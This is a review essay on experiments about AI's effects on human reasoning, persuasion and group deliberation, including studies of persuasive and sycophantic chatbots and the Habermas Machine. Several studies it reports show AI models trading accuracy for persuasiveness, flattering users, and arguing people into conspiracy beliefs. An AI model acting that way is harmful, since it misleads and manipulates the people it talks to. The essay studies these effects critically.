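Shaw and Nave let participants consult a chatbot while answering questions. Participants didn't know that it had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others confidently but wrongly. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), people who consulted the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Time pressure and incentives changed how well people did overall, but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered accuracy. Participants were more likely to surrender their judgment to the chatbot if they trusted AI more, reported enjoying thinking less, or scored lower on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar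 problems.

If those two figures held generally, consulting the chatbot would improve a person's average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 38% of the time. Relying on a source that is usually right is therefore sensible. The result is still worrying because people could have caught these errors with a little arithmetic. The accuracy scores don't show how hard people tried to check the answers, because someone who carefully reads a confident explanation and is convinced gets the same score as someone who copies the answer unread.

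Participants also still had the chatbot when they were scored, so the scores don't show whether people reason worse without it afterwards. People could reason worse in the long run if they got into the habit of accepting answers, since those who never look for errors get no practice at finding them. This effect could also weaken as people learn from experience which kinds of question a chatbot gets wrong.

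### AI help that people learn from

In some experiments, people who had worked with AI did better even after they no longer had it. Cash and colleagues cite two such experiments and describe the evidence as preliminary. Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) studied AI as a collaborator that gives feedback, and Lira and colleagues (2025) studied AI writing as a model for people to imitate. Cash and colleagues also discuss a school trial that included an AI tutor designed to question pupils and fill gaps in their knowledge. After losing access to the tutor, those pupils did no worse than pupils who had never had AI. This supports the idea that good design can prevent harm, which is a weaker claim than saying it brings a benefit.

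*Coach not crutch*, by Lira and colleagues, claims in its subtitle that AI can improve writing skill while reducing effort. If this holds up, it weakens the assumption that people who put in less effort always learn less, which underlies much of the concern about AI, including the model of knowledge collapse. A writer may learn more from one good example than from an hour of struggling with a bad draft. Whether people can learn with less effort probably depends on the skill. They can see what makes a letter clear by reading it, but they can't learn how to solve a fraction problem from the correct answer alone.

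Cash and colleagues suggest that people may also gain more from AI feedback as they become more skilled at working with AI, for instance by writing better prompts. If so, a trial with beginners would underestimate the later benefits. In the essay experiment, students who first wrote unaided and later switched to ChatGPT showed higher brain connectivity after the switch. Kosmyna took this as a hint that the timing of AI use matters. The finding comes from the same small fourth session as the evidence of cognitive debt, so it deserves the same caution.

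### Skills, knowledge and basic abilities

Cash and colleagues distinguish skills from basic cognitive abilities. Skills are learned, such as arithmetic or flying a plane. Basic abilities are general capacities that many skills use, such as selective attention and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Someone adding 47 and 38 in her head uses a skill to carry the one and working memory to keep track of it.

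Cash and colleagues think that handing practice over to AI will almost certainly make skills harder to acquire, and that acquired skills may decay without use. They see a similar risk for knowledge, but think basic abilities may be more resilient. Their main evidence for this resilience is research on cognitive training, in which people repeatedly practise tasks that demand memory or attention. Participants usually improve at those tasks but not at thinking in general. A review they cite concludes that the limited changes training produces come mostly from using mental resources more efficiently, rather than from having more of them.

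If years of ordinary thinking keep these abilities near a natural level, extra training might not raise them and AI might not lower them. But long disuse might still weaken abilities that extra training fails to raise, just as starvation can stunt a child's growth even though extra food won't make a well-fed child taller. Cash and colleagues note that schooling is associated with modest changes in basic abilities, and they leave open whether years of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, could have a similar effect. The experiments with fractions and essays can't settle this question either, because skipping a problem doesn't reveal the limits of someone's working memory, and an EEG taken during one task doesn't measure a general capacity.

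How reversible any harm would be depends on this distinction. People whose basic abilities were intact could relearn a neglected skill if they had a reason to and someone could still teach it. Until then, those abilities would not replace the skill. A juror with an excellent memory can keep two conflicting testimonies in mind, but she still has to know how to judge which is more credible.

### Lost practice, lost motivation or contrast

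The drop that Liu and colleagues measured after ten minutes has at least three possible explanations, and each suggests a different long-term effect.

People who copied answers may simply have missed the practice that the others got. The people without AI worked through a dozen or so problems and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. One of the three final fraction problems was an exact repeat of a practice problem. If so, the AI did not reduce anyone's ability, and some practice would close the gap. Liu and colleagues point out that people who asked for answers scored 10 points lower on the final problems than on their own pretest, while people without AI scored about the same on both. But the pretest contained only one-step problems, whereas two of the three final problems took several steps. The drop may therefore come from taking a harder test without having practised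 for it.

The higher skip rates are consistent with a loss of motivation. Liu and colleagues suggest that people get used to finishing a problem in seconds with AI, so working without it starts to feel slow and hard. They also suggest that people who never struggle through a problem don't find out what they are capable of. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments didn't test either. The setting may have exaggerated the effect, because participants received the same pay whether they tried or not and so had less reason to persist than a pupil in an exam.

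The drop could also be a brief reaction to losing an assistant that could supply every answer. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues gave the comparison groups in the second and third experiments a panel of worked examples or reading tips, then removed it before the final problems. Everyone therefore saw a similar change on the screen, but few people would miss a list of tips as much as they would miss the answers.

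A test the next day would help separate these explanations, because a reaction to the switch should have faded by then, while the effects of missed practice would remain. Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately after removing the AI. There is some longer-term evidence on memory. *A Narrow Review of the Research on AI's Negative Impacts* describes a randomised trial by Barcaui in which students who had studied with ChatGPT scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. A reaction to the switch could not last that long, so those students had probably learned less in the first place.

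Under any of these explanations, the 6-point gap can't be converted into a yearly rate of decline. If every ten-minute session lowered scores by 6 points, someone who began at 77% would be unable to solve any fraction problem after 13 sessions, and nobody thinks that happens. Predicting the long-run level requires knowing how much of the effect lasts until the next session, which a single-session experiment can't measure. If the drop is a contrast effect, almost none of it lasts and it doesn't accumulate over sessions. Lost motivation could accumulate, because each use of AI makes unaided work feel harder and the next use more attractive, or it could level off once people learn to switch between working with AI and working alone.

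If missed practice is the cause, the long-term effect depends largely on what the person already knows. An adult who learned fractions long ago would gain little from a dozen more problems, so the gap between her and someone who practises would soon stop growing. A ten-year-old who copies the answers may never learn fractions properly, which would make algebra much harder.

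## Experiments on persuasion and how long it lasts

The experiments with fractions and essays ended too early to show how much of an effect lasts. But several teams studying persuasion have asked people for their views before a conversation with an AI, right after it, and again weeks or months later.

### Political views after a single conversation

The largest of these projects, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom to discuss political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for that stance, and then rated their agreement again. In the average condition, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the stance than people who had no persuasive conversation. A conversation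 with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 shifted people 41–52% more than reading a 200-word message from the same model.

The models used eight strategies. Supplying facts and evidence worked best and was 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values was less persuasive than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people worry about, increased persuasion by less than half a point on average.

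Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. About 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall, but when the more persuasive version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimate that an AI with every persuasive feature they tested would shift people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5, while getting nearly 30% of its claims wrong. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive.

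A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled persuaders, including 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for randomly recruited members of the public and about 14 for the AI. After eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still shifted views by only 9.7 points.

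The AI lost its whole advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed, which cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. The share of their partner's claims that were false had almost no bearing on whether they felt the partner had lied. Good deliberation requires people to change their minds in response to evidence, but doing so doesn't protect them from being misled if they can't tell which claims are false.

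### Conspiracy beliefs

Because people respond to facts, AI can also move them towards the truth. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered those reasons with evidence over three rounds, while a comparison group discussed something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, even among people who held it deeply.

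After a 20% drop in belief, someone who was 80% sure would still be 64% sure. Most participants still believed their theory, according to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*. The psychologist Robbie Sutton argued there that the longings that draw people to such theories remain as strong as before. If he is right, people may later find another theory to satisfy them.

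The paper's data also had problems, and in 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern, which Phelan summarised in *Editorial Expression of Concern*. Costello and colleagues had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. They said that a corrected analysis gave results in the same direction and of similar size. The corrected data they released in September 2026 cover 2,044 people in the main analyses, and the 20% figure is unchanged. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, so the basic finding looks secure.

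Later experiments extended the method to antisemitic conspiracy theories (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*) and to events that had just happened. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 Americans who held conspiratorial beliefs about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations of about seven minutes lowered their confidence in these beliefs by around seven points out of 100. A sheet of 15 facts with citations had a fifth to a seventh of that effect.

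In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. A version without its usual safeguards was as good at strengthening the belief as at weakening it. People rated the AI that argued for the conspiracy more favourably than the one that argued against it, and it raised their trust in AI more. Whether such conversations improve public beliefs therefore depends heavily on who instructs the AI.

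### What remains months later

In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again one month after they had talked with GPT-4o and found that 36–42% of the persuasive effect remained. They also contacted participants in the 2026 trials again that September. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people rated the same issues again after a median of ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

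The researchers also tested donations. After talking with an AI about Save the Children, people gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a comparison group did, while professional fundraisers raised donations by about 7 pence. When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

| What people discussed | Persuader | Time to last follow-up | What remained |
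|---|---|---|---|
| Political issues (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% of the effect |
| Policy issues (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | Several AI models | 10 months (median) | 14% |
| The same policy issues | People | 10 months (median) | 5%, possibly nothing |
| Giving to charity | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4.5 months | Nothing detectable |
| A conspiracy theory the person believed (Costello and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo | 2 months | A clear reduction in belief |

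The 14% figure is imprecise. The margin of error on the remaining 1.9 points is 0.4 to 3.3, so the true share could be between about 3% and 26%. The team registered its plans for the main experiments in advance, but not its plan for this follow-up. For conspiracy beliefs, only the first of the two original experiments included follow-ups, and it had 748 participants after screening. Changes in conspiracy beliefs may last longer because the person has heard answers to their own reasons for the belief, whereas someone with a mild opinion about a policy may forget the arguments.

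The conspiracy paper published in *Science* uses "durably" in its title on the basis of a two-month follow-up. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) makes a similar claim based on a follow-up with 47 people after 14 to 16 days. Both periods are long for persuasion research but short compared with a school career or the time between elections.

The two figures for political views suggest that forgetting slows down. If 40% of an effect survived each month, almost none would be left after ten months, yet about 14% was. The experiments used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough. But if it is right, the accumulation formula would underestimate the effect of repeated conversations, because it assumes that a constant share survives each interval. If someone had an equally persuasive conversation every month and 40% of the effect survived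 each month, the total effect would level off at 1.7 times that of one conversation. If retention instead followed a smooth curve through both figures, the total would be a little over three times the effect of one conversation after a year and still growing.

### Influence that nobody intended

Most people who use a chatbot aren't using one instructed to persuade them, but it may still influence them by agreeing with whatever they say. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments which found that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI could make people's political views more extreme and make them less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. The paper's own results were more mixed. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other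 person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral AI did.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments with repeated exposure. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either had no AI or discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. People with the affirming AI became no more certain than those with the neutral one, but they became less satisfied with their real social contacts, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. They were also nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from close friends and family, though they spent no less time with other people.

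These differences are small, but they could matter for deliberation over longer periods. If people gradually took their problems to an AI that always agrees, instead of to friends who can tell them they are being unfair, they would hear fewer objections even if no single conversation changed their opinion. Many might choose to do this. When 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, 55% preferred to continue with the affirming one, mainly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to.

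*Tailored to you* (2026) also tested repeated conversations, here about relationships. Personalised models affected how receptive people were to advice and how much they told the AI. But many other changes appeared in every group, including the one whose model was not personalised. The paper suggests that repeated exposure may have caused these changes. Since every group talked to an AI, other explanations, such as people getting used to the survey, are hard to rule out.

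Writing assistants can influence opinions without any conversation. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. Both their posts and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards moved towards that side. The researchers biased the assistant on purpose, but a commercial product could favour one side without its maker intending it or its users noticing.

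A later study, *Reactive Writers* (2026), offers an explanation. Its participants accepted only suggestions they agreed with, so they could reasonably feel that the text expressed their own views. But they were choosing from ideas the assistant had suggested, and those ideas took up attention they might have used to think of others. The paper compares this to how newspapers influence which issues the public considers important. It doesn't claim to have proved cause and effect. Its assistant was also openly opinionated, so a more neutral one may have less influence.

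Small biases can also grow as people and AI learn from each other. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot had people judge whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad. The participants leaned slightly towards sad, and an algorithm trained on their answers leaned further. Seeing the algorithm's answers then made new participants more biased, more than seeing other people's answers did. Accurate algorithms improved people's judgements. This is evidence for one pass through the feedback loop in the formal models, but people have more reason to resist a suggestion about abortion or taxes than one about a blurry expression.

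### Changing a belief and changing how people weigh evidence

Most persuasion trials measure only whether people change a belief, not whether they change how they weigh evidence. Suppose a chatbot persuades a resident that the council isn't hiding its traffic figures by showing her where they were published. If she then starts looking for the original figures whenever someone makes such an accusation, she has also changed how she weighs evidence. This second change matters more in the long run because it affects what she will believe about questions that haven't come up yet.

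*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports an experiment in which 557 participants tried to discover a hidden rule about sequences of numbers, in a variant of a classic puzzle that starts from the sequence 2, 4, 6. People often guess a rule that is too narrow, such as even numbers that rise by two, and more examples that fit the guess won't expose the mistake. Participants who used an ordinary chatbot found the rule about as rarely as those whose chatbot was instructed to be sycophantic, and they were similarly overconfident. Participants found the rule five times as often when the AI drew its examples without regard to their guesses. The experiment shows how an AI can distort the evidence people reason from, but because participants had the AI throughout, it doesn't show whether they reason differently later.

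*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long experiment in which 67 participants judged whether news items were real or fabricated, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% on average while they were using it, but their unassisted accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start.

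The paper interprets this as growing dependence on AI, but another of its results is evidence against this. At each stage participants also judged items before they talked to the chatbot, and their accuracy on those did not change significantly. People who had lost the skill should have done worse there too. The decline may instead be a brief reaction to losing the chatbot's help, similar to one explanation for the drop in the fraction experiments. Each test included only four new items, so a few difficult ones could have affected the scores. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that being corrected teaches people to spot fakes, and weaker reason to think it makes them worse at it.

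Some evidence suggests improvement. Costello and colleagues found that a conversation about one conspiracy theory also reduced belief in unrelated ones. New Atlas reports that after a second attempt on Trump's life, two months after the first, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth about it would be hidden from the public. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment was inconclusive.

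These people may have learned to ask for better evidence or become more dismissive of conspiracy theories in general. Either change would lower their scores, but only the first would help them if officials really were covering something up. An experiment could distinguish the two by including some true conspiracies among the false ones. Ibrahim and colleagues measured a related quality, intellectual humility, or willingness to accept that one may be wrong. Using the affirming AI for three weeks, rather than the neutral one, made practically no difference to participants' humility.

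### Why single effects do not simply add up

If one conversation leaves a shift of 1.9 points after ten months, it doesn't follow that fifty conversations would leave a shift of 95. Even apart from forgetting and the limits of the scale, the trials remove most of what gets in the way of persuasion in ordinary life, so their results can't simply be multiplied.

One such obstacle is attention. In the 2026 trials, participants earned about £12 an hour, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few people would spend that long discussing policy with a stranger without pay. Pew's election survey suggests that conversations with chatbots about politics are still fairly rare. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this an important limit on AI persuasion outside the laboratory. People who already like arguing with chatbots about politics could have many more such conversations than average,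 so any long-run effect might be concentrated in a small group.

Opposing messages can also limit persuasion. In an experiment by Betsy Sinclair and colleagues, described by WashU (2026), 4,293 registered US voters read a persuasive article promoting a false election claim. Some had first read a short AI-written article warning them about the claim. Confidence in the claim rose by 0.43 points on a 10-point scale among voters who hadn't read the warning and fell slightly among those who had. The warning's effect had also weakened a week later. In a real campaign, the result would depend on how often and how recently each side reached people, which a trial with only one persuader can't show.

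People may also become harder to persuade with each conversation. An AI that persuades mainly by supplying facts has fewer new ones to offer the second time. Evidence that people come to distrust AI persuaders is weak so far. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't made them less persuasive. Repetition can even help a persuader. Rani and colleagues cite research showing that people find a claim more believable after hearing it several times, including when they know the subject well.

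Only experiments with repeated conversations can show which of these tendencies is stronger, and there are very few. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a dataset in which people discussed one subject, such as climate change or health misinformation, with an AI over four weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for much longer, but participants discussed a different issue in each session within a study. They say earlier follow-ups of AI conversations lasted only one and two months, and theirs is the only trial here that followed people for more than three months. They leave to future research whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

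Even a lasting change of opinion may not change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and found that those that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. In its second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst way to get them to act, for instance by signing a petition. Conversely, a campaign could gain signatures from people whose opinions had barely changed.

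## Experiments on group discussion and shared ideas

Persuasion experiments study people one at a time, but councils, juries and electorates reach judgements together. A group can be wiser than its members because one person's mistakes may cancel out another's. This works best when members gather information independently and differ enough for some to notice what others miss, and when the group combines their views fairly.

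Variety matters during discussion as well as in the final vote. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes an event in Colorado where liberals moved further left and conservatives further right after discussing three political issues. It also cites newer work in which well-structured discussion made even like-minded groups less extreme.

### Shared errors in a majority vote

Suppose 101 residents vote on whether closing the high street would send more traffic past the school. Each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, so the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Now suppose some of them ask the same AI, which is right 80% of the time, and vote as it suggests.

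| Residents who copy the AI | Chance that an average resident is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 11 | 62% | 95% |
| 21 | 64% | 86% |
| 61 | 72% | 80% |

Each person who copies the AI becomes more likely to be right, but the group's vote becomes less reliable because all the followers are wrong whenever the AI is wrong. Once 51 people follow it, the other votes can't change the result.

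With other invented numbers, a group would do better to adopt the AI's answer. A committee of five people who are each right 60% of the time reaches the right answer only 68% of the time, so it would gain by adopting the AI's answer. So would a large electorate in which most people share a misconception. Real residents also read the same newspapers, so their unaided vote would probably be right less than 98% of the time. Groups lose the most by adopting the AI's answer when they are large and their members know different things.

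A group may not notice the loss. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* cites research in which people mistakenly counted repeated information as separate evidence, as the users in the lock-in model did. If 80 of the 101 residents agreed because most of them had asked the same chatbot, the residents might feel surer than if they had split 60 to 41 unaided.

### How the Habermas Machine works

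The Habermas Machine is an AI system from Google DeepMind that helps a group find a statement its members can all accept. It takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, spending around 15 minutes on each:

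1. Each person privately writes an opinion with reasons, typically about 65 words long.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the group, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, judging from what that person wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting votes in an election. It shows the leading candidates to the group, whose members then rank them for real.
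5. Each person privately criticises the winning statement. The machine drafts revised statements that take account of the criticisms, and the group ranks those too.

The voting rule has to keep similar statements from splitting the vote. Suppose 60% of a group wants to close the high street, but two almost identical closure plans get 30% each. A plan with 40% support would then win a simple count of first choices. The Habermas Machine uses a ranked-choice rule that avoids this. When Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which mattered, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's approval of the statements.

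Members never talk to each other. They deal only with the machine, much as a mediator in a dispute might shuttle between two rooms.

### Preferences and agreement

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 six-person groups. They randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator and offered that person a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and their statements were shorter. Group members still approved of the machine's statements more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of the group's opinions.

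Criticism improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version to the original about two-thirds of the time. They also preferred the revised version to a later one from a machine that hadn't seen their criticisms, so their preference wasn't just due to the extra work they had put in by then.

Agreement, measured as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, rose by about eight points on average. In a five-person group, going from a 3–2 split to 4–1 raises it by 40 points, so the average effect is like one person joining the majority in one of every five such groups. In a comparison experiment, people read and rated each other's opinions without mediation, and agreement did not change, so exposure to other views was not enough on its own. However, agreement also seemed to rise in the rounds that human mediators won, so the benefit may come from good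 mediation rather than anything specific to AI.

Opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, but the machine's statements also reflected minority views. Minorities made up 29% of groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the machine's first statements and 36% in its revised ones. Ordinary chatbots may represent minorities less well. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* cites a study by Zhu and colleagues (2025) in which language models' summaries consistently underrepresented minority views.

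### Agreement and accuracy

Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks. They found some evidence that separate groups moved in the same direction on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit did not change.

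Groups that reach the same conclusion separately might have found the better argument. But they could also, like the residents who consulted the same AI, share the errors of the one machine that wrote statements for all of them. Tessler and colleagues found no reliable link between how far the statements leaned towards one side and how far groups moved. That is reassuring about political slant, but it is weaker evidence about the machine's choice of reasons, because two statements can take the same position while drawing attention to different facts.

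These results show that the groups agreed more, but not that they reached better judgements. The assembly left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally hear, and the machine doesn't check facts. If everyone had believed the same false traffic figure, the machine could have helped them produce a well-written statement based on it.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe (2025) that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. A town council could use a statement that said precisely where residents disagreed. But the machine will write such statements only if people rank them highly,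 and people may prefer warmer, vaguer ones.

### Larger groups and real decisions

Vagueness is a greater worry in larger groups. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), warns that a system seeking approval from thousands of people might produce short, bland statements. It suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would look for common ground at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage and see where an objection had disappeared. Nobody has yet shown that this works, and a minority spread thinly across the tables could lose a little influence at each stage.

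The follow-up also asks whether people would take part in good faith if a real policy depended on the outcome. Someone who learned how the machine weighs opinions might exaggerate their own, which participants in the experiments had little reason to do.

Trials of other systems resemble real politics more closely. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a Finnish experiment by Grönlund and colleagues (2024) that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on an online platform without a human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three formats. This suggests software can take over routine jobs such as sharing out speaking time, though similar shifts don't prove the discussions were equally good.

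In London, Camden Council has taken part in Waves, a €1 million trial of digital democracy tools. More than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they needed social care, and 41 of them, randomly selected to reflect the borough's population, then discussed it in three online sessions. Demos, the think tank that runs the trial with its partners, reports in *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* that participants bonded, but several would have liked to see each other during the audio-only parts. With the Habermas Machine, participants cannot hear each other either, which may help shy people to be frank but gives the group little chance to build the trust its members might need to carry out what they agreed.

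*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports an "AI penalty" in a German survey experiment, in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help to run it. If people who distrust AI stay away, even a larger assembly could be less representative.

### Rephrasing, moderation and context notes

Other tools try to improve how people talk to each other. In *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023), Argyle and colleagues paired political opponents online. In some pairs, one person had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested three ways to phrase a message more considerately before it was sent. The person could accept a suggestion, edit it or ignore all three. People used the suggestions about two-thirds of the time, and their partners, who had no assistant, rated the conversation four points higher out of 100, according to Nautilus. The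 effect was small, and participants' views on the policy they discussed did not change, which the researchers had intended.

Politeness is only part of good deliberation. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that ChatGPT made online political discussion less hostile, even between opponents. It also encouraged replies that matched the politics of the original post, which made the discussion more polarised. So a forum could become more pleasant while its members answered fewer opposing arguments.

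AI can also help people prepare for a discussion in which it takes no part. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute activities. Some talked with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Groups of three participants then discussed a policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes).

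The chatbot groups had better discussions, with about 62% of them scoring above the median video group on an index of justified arguments, respect and attempts at compromise. Written reflection made no detectable difference to the discussion and left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did. The chatbot helped mainly in groups whose members disagreed beforehand. In groups where nobody disagreed, scores were similar across all three conditions.

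The scoring is a weakness because the language model behind the chatbot also marked the discussions, and its marks might be biased towards the style of argument it had encouraged. Li and colleagues compared its marks with those of another model and checked 108 messages by hand, which makes a serious error less likely. Most differences in attitude between the conditions had disappeared by the end of the discussion. Li and colleagues suspect that people who talked with the chatbot had simply gained some of the benefits of group discussion early.

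Talking to an AI does not seem to replace group discussion. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 conversations between people and language models with earlier deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of citizens receives balanced information and discusses it. Opinions tended to move in similar directions in both, but only the polls clearly brought Democrats and Republicans closer together.

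On X, volunteers write Community Notes that add context to misleading posts, and a note appears publicly if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. In *Supernotes* (2025), De and colleagues had a language model combine several proposed notes into many candidate versions, then used past ratings to predict which one a varied audience would find most helpful. People preferred the result to the best existing note about three-quarters of the time. The method resembles the Habermas Machine's simulated election and shares a limitation, since predicting what people will find helpful doesn't establish whether a note is true. The experiment didn't test whether readers of such notes became better at judging posts without them.

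### Better work that is more alike

A group also needs a good supply of ideas to choose from. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, had about 300 people write very short stories. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas to be more creative and better written, and the least creative writers gained most. But those stories resembled each other more than the stories people wrote alone.

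Like the residents who copied the AI's vote, each writer had a good reason to use the AI, but the collection as a whole was worse as a result. This could be a considerable problem for a town asking the public how to revive its high street, because the town needs one outstanding proposal more than a hundred decent ones that all suggest a weekend market.

In *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (2025), Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch later found the same pattern in other tasks. They reanalysed earlier experiments on everyday creative problems, such as inventing a toy, and found that ideas varied less among people who had used ChatGPT.

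Whether writing with a language model makes people's essays more alike depends on the model and how people use it. Padmakumar and He (2024), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, had people write argumentative essays with one of two models. Essays became more alike with a model further trained on human feedback, but not with an older model without that training. The text people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so the similarity came from the model's text.

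In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) showed more than 800 people ideas from earlier participants, sometimes mixed with ideas from ChatGPT, before asking for their own. When many of the examples came from AI, the group's ideas became more varied, but individual ideas were no more creative. This is the reverse of what Doshi and Hauser found, possibly because people were adding AI ideas to human ones instead of starting from an AI's suggestion.

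A designer can also aim for variety directly. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that followed a discussion, looked for arguments nobody had made and introduced them. The range of arguments widened, whether or not participants knew the bot was an AI. But if the same bot joined every discussion in a country, it might broaden each one while making them more alike. Experiments on single groups cannot detect this convergence, which is the outcome that matters most for public language and opinion.

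### Losing the practice of arguing

People who always reach agreement through a mediator may get less practice at arguing, because they don't have to find words that an opponent will accept or sit through an awkward silence after an unfair remark. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships that constitute democratic participation. *Habermolt* (2026), by contrast, proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because even with an AI mediator people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. This would allow far more views to enter a debate, but the people represented would get almost no practice at arguing.

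A reasonable reply is that most people get little practice in formal deliberation anyway. Citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, and even well-funded deliberative polls reach only a few hundred people. Public consultations reach more, but participants mostly submit their views without answering anyone else's. Reading and criticising a group statement gives extra practice to someone who would otherwise fill in a comment form.

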